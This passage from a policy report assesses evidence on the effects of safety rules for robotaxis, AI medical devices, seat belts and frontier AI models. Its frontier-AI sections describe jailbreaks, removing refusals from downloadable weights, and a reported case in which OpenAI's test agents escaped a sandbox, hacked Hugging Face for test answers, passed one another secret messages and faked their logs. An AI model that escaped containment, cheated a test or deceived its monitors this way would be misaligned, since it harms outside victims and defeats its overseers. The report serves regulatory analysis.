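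The fines were tiny compared with that investment, but losing the permit stopped the business in its main city. Without crash reports and video, the state might never have learned what the car did after its first stop. The case is good evidence that a permit gives a regulator real power over a company, at least when other agencies can check the company's account of events.

The harm prevented by the suspension is much harder to measure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police, and none in 2024. But many of Cruise's passengers presumably switched to cars with human drivers, and Cruise published too little about its mileage for anyone to work out whether those drivers were safer than its driverless cars.

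### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used that mileage to compare Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would never report to the police, so the researchers read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 159 of the 736 crashes across all companies met this standard, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which runs to June 2026 and adds Atlanta. Both analyses exclude freeways.

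| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 50 million miles: reportable to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| IIHS, 50 million miles: nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, 271 million miles: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, 271 million miles: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

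The intervals in the last two rows are approximate. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. The intervals treat the human figures as exact and the Waymo counts as Poisson. They cover only chance variation, and a poor choice of human benchmark could introduce a larger error.

IIHS estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71, more than five times as many. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Waymo's weighting brings the comparison closer to like-for-like but relies on more assumptions. A deliberately harsh check compares Waymo's own injury rate, 0.67, with the lower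 human rate from IIHS, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though it includes minor injuries that human drivers might not report.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of empty cars using federal reports from all operators. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes in the comparison and 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless crashes where the automated car had an occupant, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes injury, but they don't explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less common.

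Federal data can also mislead if readers treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. The numbers differ because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. If any tow counts, reversing crashes seem to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Those reversing crashes no longer count as serious if the measure includes only tows of the other vehicle.

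Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same kinds of road. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. The IIHS study included only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether the risk to cyclists was higher or lower. It also provides no crash rate for any other company.

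The effect on a whole city depends on what the robotaxis replace. Based on Waymo's figures, 100 million robotaxi miles lead to 67 injury crashes. If all those miles replace human driving, they prevent 377 injury crashes by human drivers. If half of them replace bus trips or are extra miles driven empty, they prevent about 189, ignoring any injuries on the buses. The service would reduce injuries overall if more than about 18% of its miles replaced human driving.

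### Did the rules make Waymo safer?

These studies compare Waymo with human drivers. To find out whether the rules made Waymo safer, researchers would have to compare it with what it would have done without them. Waymo has strong reasons to be careful even without rules. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes damaged public confidence and ended driverless programs, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023. The companies still operating are those that avoided such a crash, so their record is weak evidence about the typical developer.

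Arizona requires much less of these companies than California does, but comparing the two states doesn't clearly show whether stricter rules reduce harm. Measured against local drivers, the IIHS injury figures show a larger reduction in Phoenix (81%) than in San Francisco (76%), while Waymo's figures show a smaller one (71% against 90%). The order therefore depends on the choice of benchmark. Waymo can also use what it learns in one state to improve its cars in the other.

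The June 2025 changes offer a somewhat better test. Companies had to report injuries and airbag deployments both before and after the changes, so researchers can compare the rates per mile. But Waymo was improving its software and entering new areas throughout, and no similar company remained under the old rules.

### Why there is still no answer on deaths

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Human drivers in the same places were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have about a 33% chance (e⁻¹·¹) of having none.

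At the same human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's true risk were half as high, its cars would average three over that distance, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result. Its figure for serious injury or death is encouraging, but it is based on about three cases, too few to establish whether the risk of death alone is lower.

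More miles of driving data make a safety estimate more reliable only if the older data still reflects how the current car drives. Waymo pools its results across software versions, and one faulty update could affect its whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers don't all develop the same fault at the same time. Regulators therefore also need tests before each major update and the power to stop the fleet, however good its past safety record is.

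### Review before sale for medical devices

Medical devices face more checks before sale than cars do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes. Most devices in class I, such as bandages, need no review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most AI software that reads scans. For class III, which includes implanted pacemakers, the company must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

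Most AI devices reach the market by a shorter route, known as 510(k) clearance. The company picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Clearance often doesn't require a clinical trial.

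Comparing a new device with one already cleared, called its predicate, saves time when a company makes a small change to a proven product. But small differences can add up. Suppose software A finds 95% of brain bleeds, and reviewers accept a new product if it comes within two percentage points of its predicate (an invented margin). Software B finds 93%, C is compared with B and finds 91%, and D is compared with C and finds 89%. Each passes, but D misses more than twice as many bleeds as A. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced such chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices went back to a predicate without AI.

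Clearance also doesn't guarantee published evidence from patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices, or 43%.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), published in JAMA Health Forum, found that of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 (about 6%) were later recalled, in 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

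The early timing suggests that some faults were there from the start and that better testing might have caught them. Missing validation may have caused recalls, but the study can't show that it did. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices and had more than 90% of the recall events. They may sell more units, which gives faults more chances to show up, or they may face more pressure to launch early. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many patients each device served.

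Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A recall can fix a fault before anyone is hurt, and a dangerous device that nobody suspects is never recalled. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, but when software misses a tumour, the harm can look like the ordinary course of the disease, and the doctor may never learn that the software should have detected it.

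Recent US changes make evidence gathered after sale more important. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a company can get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes to its AI and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application each time. Patients get improvements sooner, but their safety depends on the company carrying out the tests properly. In January 2026, the FDA also widened the range of software for advising doctors that it does not intend to review.

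In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent assessor. The AI Act's additional duties for such devices now start in August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that those duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, arguing that device law already imposes many of the same requirements. The two sets of rules do overlap, since device law requires clinical evidence. But regulators can't show how often AI devices now fail, which weakens the case for dropping the AI duties.

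### Seat belts, stability control and risk compensation

There is better evidence on older vehicle rules. US cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but only about 14% of people wore them in the early 1980s. States then began to require people to wear them, at different times and with different enforcement. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that such a law raised use by about 11 percentage points if police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, and by about 22 if they could stop a car for the belt alone. Since the belts were the same, the difference came from enforcement.

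In *The effects of mandatory seatbelt laws on seatbelt use, motor vehicle fatalities, and crash-related injuries among youths*, Carpenter and Stehr (2008) estimated that the laws also cut traffic deaths among people of high school age by 8%. They used more than 20 changes in state laws between 1991 and 2005, comparing states that changed their laws with states that had not yet done so. Their estimate therefore measures the effect of the laws, and not only how well belts work.

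Stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, shows how much larger a technology's benefit can be than the benefit of requiring it. When NHTSA required it in 2007, the agency expected it to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every car had it. But manufacturers already planned to fit it to about 71% of 2011 models, so NHTSA credited the rule itself with only about 1,500 to 2,500 of those lives. The agency later estimated from crash records that stability control saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015, including lives saved in cars whose makers would have fitted it anyway.

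The best-known challenge to such rules is the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Peltzman noted that engineering studies implied highway deaths would be 20% higher without the required safety devices, but he argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks, which had cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. If a device halves drivers' chance of dying in a crash but they then crash twice as often, the number of driver deaths stays the same and pedestrian deaths rise.

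Critics replied that Peltzman's data mixed road users the standards protected with others, such as motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing for separate reasons. Cohen and Einav found no significant support for the same effect with seat belt laws, although belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed. However, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) supported the effect in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, finding that drivers with airbags and antilock brakes traded much of the added safety for faster trips.

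Risk compensation occurs with some devices, but later evidence has not supported Peltzman's claim that it cancels the benefit of safety rules in general. This behavior is a greater concern for driver assistance than for robotaxis, because a robotaxi's passenger does not drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that many people put too much trust in systems that still need their attention. Evaluations of such systems should therefore count crashes on the road, because laboratory tests of the braking would miss changes in how people drive.

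### What made measurement possible

Researchers could measure the effect of seat belt laws because deaths are hard to hide, states report them the same way, and mileage and population figures show how many people were at risk. Researchers studying AI products have only some of these advantages.

| | Countable harm | Known exposure | Compulsory reporting | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
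| Ordinary cars | Yes | Yes, from government estimates | Yes, though many minor crashes go unreported | Yes |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes, voluntarily | Yes | Yes |
| Other robotaxis | Yes | Mostly unknown | Yes | Yes |
| AI medical devices | Only partly | Mostly unknown | Yes, for known deaths and serious injuries | Yes |

The power to withdraw a product gives companies a reason to report honestly and lets a regulator act on what it learns, though it doesn't measure harm. Cruise lost its permit after one crash and an incomplete account of it, long before its cars had driven enough miles to judge their safety statistically.

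Of the missing data, exposure (how much a product is used) is the easiest to collect. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its miles each month by location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. Companies already need much of this information to run their fleets. For medical software, the equivalent would be the number of patients whose scans it read, ideally with a specialist rechecking a sample. Neither figure would prove that a rule worked, but without them a regulator can't tell a safer product from one that was used less.

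## Results from safeguards and laws for the most advanced models

Laws on frontier models target disasters that have not happened yet, so regulators have nothing to count that is comparable to self-driving car crashes. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. An early test of that view came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and hacked another company. California's law had been in force for half a year, but a state official said it did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

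### What the safeguards do and how hard they are to defeat

Developers of frontier models mainly use four kinds of safeguard:

- They train the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- They run filters, usually smaller AI models, that check what users write and what the model answers.
- They monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations, so that they can suspend someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions.
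- They protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without the filters or the monitoring.

These safeguards mostly make misuse less likely. Monitoring can also make it less severe if the developer catches an attacker partway through a long project.

Testers measure refusals and filters by trying to get past them. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on almost any dangerous question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found one for every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for questions about biological weapons in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Seven hours of expert work would stop most casual users, but a well-funded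 group could easily do it. Whoever finds a jailbreak can also share it, and until the developer notices and fixes the weakness, the next attacker needs almost no time.

Filters that block attacks also block some harmless requests. Anthropic measured both effects in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In an automated test, prepared attacks succeeded 86% of the time without its filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24% more computing power. In a later public contest, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking the system, and one found a universal jailbreak.

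A 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate would mean 3.8 million extra refusals a year for a chatbot with a billion legitimate requests. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version of the filter refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500,000 requests in a billion, and needed far less computing power. This supports AEI's point about detailed rules, since a law that prescribed the 2025 design would have kept the less efficient filter in use.

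The figures come from a developer testing its own product, and both models and attackers have improved since then. Filters also give no protection when the developer switches them off, as OpenAI did for the test that led to the hack.

### Why downloadable weights weaken the rules

Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run these models on their own computers, without the developer's filters or account monitoring. The trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them with further training.

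Anterola and colleagues, in estimating the harm a model could add, allow for more harm if its weights can be downloaded than if the public uses it through the developer's servers. They say their evidence is weakest on how much each kind of release changes the harm, so the direction of this difference is clearer than its size.

Legal duties have the same problem, because a developer can't report an incident it never sees or shut down a copy on someone else's computer. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that countless models are already free to download, many of them from developers overseas.

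A rule on hosted models can still reduce harm, though by less than a test of their safeguards would suggest. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a hosted model for cyberattacks, and new safeguards stop 950 of them (the figures are invented). If 380 of the 950 turn to a downloadable model that helps them half as much, they do as much harm as 190 people with the hosted model. Adding the 50 who still get through brings the total to the equivalent of 240 people, so harm falls by 76% instead of 95%. If the downloadable model helps them just as much, harm falls by only 57%.

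Testing a downloadable model matters most before the developer publishes the weights. A rule that blocked publication would deprive researchers and small firms of models they can inspect and adapt, and foreign developers could ignore it.

### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier models. CSIS found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess the model's dangerous abilities, and reduce the risks. The laws differ more in their dates, deadlines and outside checks.

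| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Reports required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year | No |

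The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU deadlines are in a code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. California's bill gained an audit requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. Developers there only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

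Maximum penalties differ widely between California and the EU. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and nobody else can sue over a missing report or a false statement, according to the National Law Review. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, in California.

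The state laws focus mostly on severity. They require the frameworks to cover only catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and rights violations, and it can extend its duties to smaller models case by case because of their abilities, as the think tank Third Way notes. Reporting deadlines depend on severity too. The EU code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report less urgent harms, and California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

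SB 53 addresses likelihood only loosely, through developers' risk assessments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no standards for these assessments and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore describe a terrible outcome at length without estimating its probability. Large developers must also send the state a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If developers estimate probabilities at all, the estimates will most likely appear in these summaries.

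### The hack that was not a reportable incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

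About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. Hugging Face's defences, not OpenAI's monitoring, therefore limited the harm.

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident that developers must report. It has four categories:

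1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

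The first three depend on the severity of harm that has already happened. Under the first, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model unless someone gets hurt. Only the fourth covers a rise in the likelihood of catastrophe, and a case has to meet every part of it. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack might count as deception and was arguably outside what the test was designed to provoke. But they doubted that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because it hurt nobody and did little financial damage.

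On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Their report makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

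Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the fourth category requires officials to know, before they get the report, whether a model deceived anyone and what this implies about future risk. That usually becomes clear only after an investigation. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a security failure. To keep the burden low, they suggest a short notice first and details later, and would let companies combine less urgent cases in periodic reports.

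The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason not to require reports of every stolen password, but it doesn't justify excluding a case in which a developer's own models broke out of a test and attacked an outside company. Even a report under the current law would have revealed little, because the law requires little more than a date and a brief summary.

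### Compliance in California so far

Large developers publish safety frameworks, but many did so before any law required it, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence that the laws changed what companies do. In May 2024, leading AI companies promised in Seoul to set limits beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. METR later examined 12 published policies and found that nine had limits on dangerous abilities and eight had conditions for halting development, according to Anterola and colleagues. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking a published framework.

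The first public dispute about such a breach came in February 2026. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI rejected the accusation because it read its framework as requiring them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute is over the wording of the framework, which OpenAI wrote and could have made clearer.

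At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". None of the July breakouts, including similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A lack of incident reports would therefore not show that nothing had gone wrong.

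Duball reported at the start of October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun an investigation after the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued on 16 November. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. A court has not yet ruled on the claim. If he wins, other developers will have a reason to improve their security that doesn't depend on how a statute defines an incident. But the state might have had nothing to investigate if the victim hadn't detected and disclosed the hack and OpenAI hadn't chosen to explain it.

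### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies' record on voluntary commitments gives some idea of what would happen without a law. In 2023, companies made eight commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models' weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the possible points, though OpenAI scored 83%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

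The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score poorly. They still give reason to doubt that promises alone tell outsiders enough. Mandatory publication should help most with this problem, at least for the companies that disclosed nothing.

Publication does less to stop a company from weakening its promises. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but did not yet set a limit. The February 2026 version dropped the category without setting a limit, as Anterola and colleagues recount, although Anthropic continued to test for the ability. SB 53 allows a developer to make such a change if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The public can then see the change, but a company can still avoid a penalty by rewriting a promise before breaking it.

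AI companies still make voluntary promises alongside the laws. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House in September 2026 on independent audits and internal controls. An audit under this commitment could be as thorough as one under the Illinois law, but the company could also limit what the auditors examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. At its request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

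### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government's strongest action on frontier models so far did not rely on any AI safety law. In early June President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order created no licensing system, and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

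On 12 June, the Commerce Department then used an existing power to issue an export control directive that barred anyone without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, and the government allowed them back on 1 July, according to an October Lawfare analysis of licensing. In June, after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved.

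Little of the reasoning became public. According to CSIS, an earlier Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. This ability bears on both the severity and the likelihood of an attack, but officials also needed to know how many attackers would get access, how often safeguards would stop them, and how quickly defenders could repair the weaknesses. Officials appear to have published no estimates of these, and no test that the models had to pass before they could return.

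Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. The Trump administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But officials could have withheld the technical findings and still published the kind of harm they feared, a rough probability range and the conditions for ending the restriction. California at least gave public reasons when it suspended Cruise's permits.

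It is hard to say whether the withdrawal reduced harm. If the two models added a 1% yearly chance of a major attack (an invented figure), keeping them off the market for 19 days would lower the chance of one by about 0.05 percentage points, and the risk would resume on 1 July. The pause would be worth much more if Anthropic used it to strengthen the safeguards, or if software companies used it to fix weaknesses that the models could find. But legitimate users also lost access, including defenders who wanted to find the same weaknesses first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow US innovation and help Chinese competitors.

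The episode shows that a government with the legal power can get a hosted model off the market within days. It could not have done this with a model with downloadable weights.

### What to measure when no catastrophe has happened

SB 53 has been in force for about 11 months without a catastrophe, but that shows very little about whether it works. Suppose someone began the year thinking guardrails were equally likely to leave the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5% or to cut it to 0.4%, the two figures from the survey of experts. After 11 months without an epidemic, that person should raise their estimate of the chance that guardrails work only from 50% to about 50.3%.

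The quiet year doesn't support the case for the laws, nor does it prove that the danger was imaginary. The hack is more informative. Eight members of Congress had called the concerns behind SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, "hypothetical", and two years later a developer lost control of its agents during a test. One of the steps towards some catastrophes has now occurred, though that doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

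Regulators can measure several of those steps directly:

| Measure | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|
| Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak | Misuse has become harder |
| Legitimate requests that filters refuse | Safeguards cost ordinary users less |
| Escapes per 1,000 test runs | Developers contain their models better |
| Time from an escape to its detection | Developers can stop a failure sooner |
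| Time from detection to a report | Government and victims can respond sooner |

Models escape their test environments often enough to provide useful statistics. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models did so and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Suppose developers have an average of 40 such escapes a year, independent of one another. If a rule had no effect, the chance of a year with 20 or fewer would be well under one in a hundred. A regulator could therefore detect a halving within a year, whereas evidence about epidemics would take centuries to collect.

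The count would need to appear alongside the number of test runs and follow a consistent reporting rule. Several companies disclosed incidents only after OpenAI did, so part of the increase in known cases in 2026 comes from greater openness. Developers could improve every figure in the table by testing less aggressively, so an outside auditor should set some of the tests.

If safeguards really do make finding a jailbreak take ten times as long, the chance of a catastrophe probably falls, but not necessarily by a factor of ten. Some attackers will persist, and others will switch to a downloadable model.

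According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 should eventually be useful by producing evidence that eases the dilemma between regulating too early and too late. By that standard, the law's first year was disappointing. The most important new evidence about loss of control came from a victim, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and from researchers OpenAI had admitted on its own terms.

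### Too weak or too costly

Critics who think the laws are too weak focus on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 support this argument fairly well. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

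Wiener goes further and believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May. But nobody can know whether an audit would have prevented an escape through a flaw that no one had found. There is a stronger case that audits would help people learn of such failures sooner.

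Newsom's administration now recommends much of what he vetoed. Its November proposals include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. Legislators have not yet passed these proposals.

Critics who find the laws too costly worry more about fifty different sets of state rules than about any single requirement. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that one or two large states with the strictest rules would in effect regulate the whole country. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal law that overrides them.

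State laws on frontier models have so far varied less than this suggests. The three states define reportable incidents identically, and a developer could write one framework for all of them, although deadlines and audits differ and each new state could add another variation. Illinois also places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the burden on start-ups is light. The cost argument is much stronger against open-ended powers to delay a release, like those the federal government used in June, because a company can't plan for a standard it has never seen.

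OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's support weakens the claim that better incident reports would ruin the companies that have to write them. It doesn't prove that the reporting duty is a good one, because a large developer may welcome a duty that its smaller rivals would find harder to afford.

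A single federal law could spare developers the duplication that Londono and Thierer object to. But if it copied the states' current definition of an incident and overrode stronger state laws, developers anywhere in the country could legally keep a similar hack secret.
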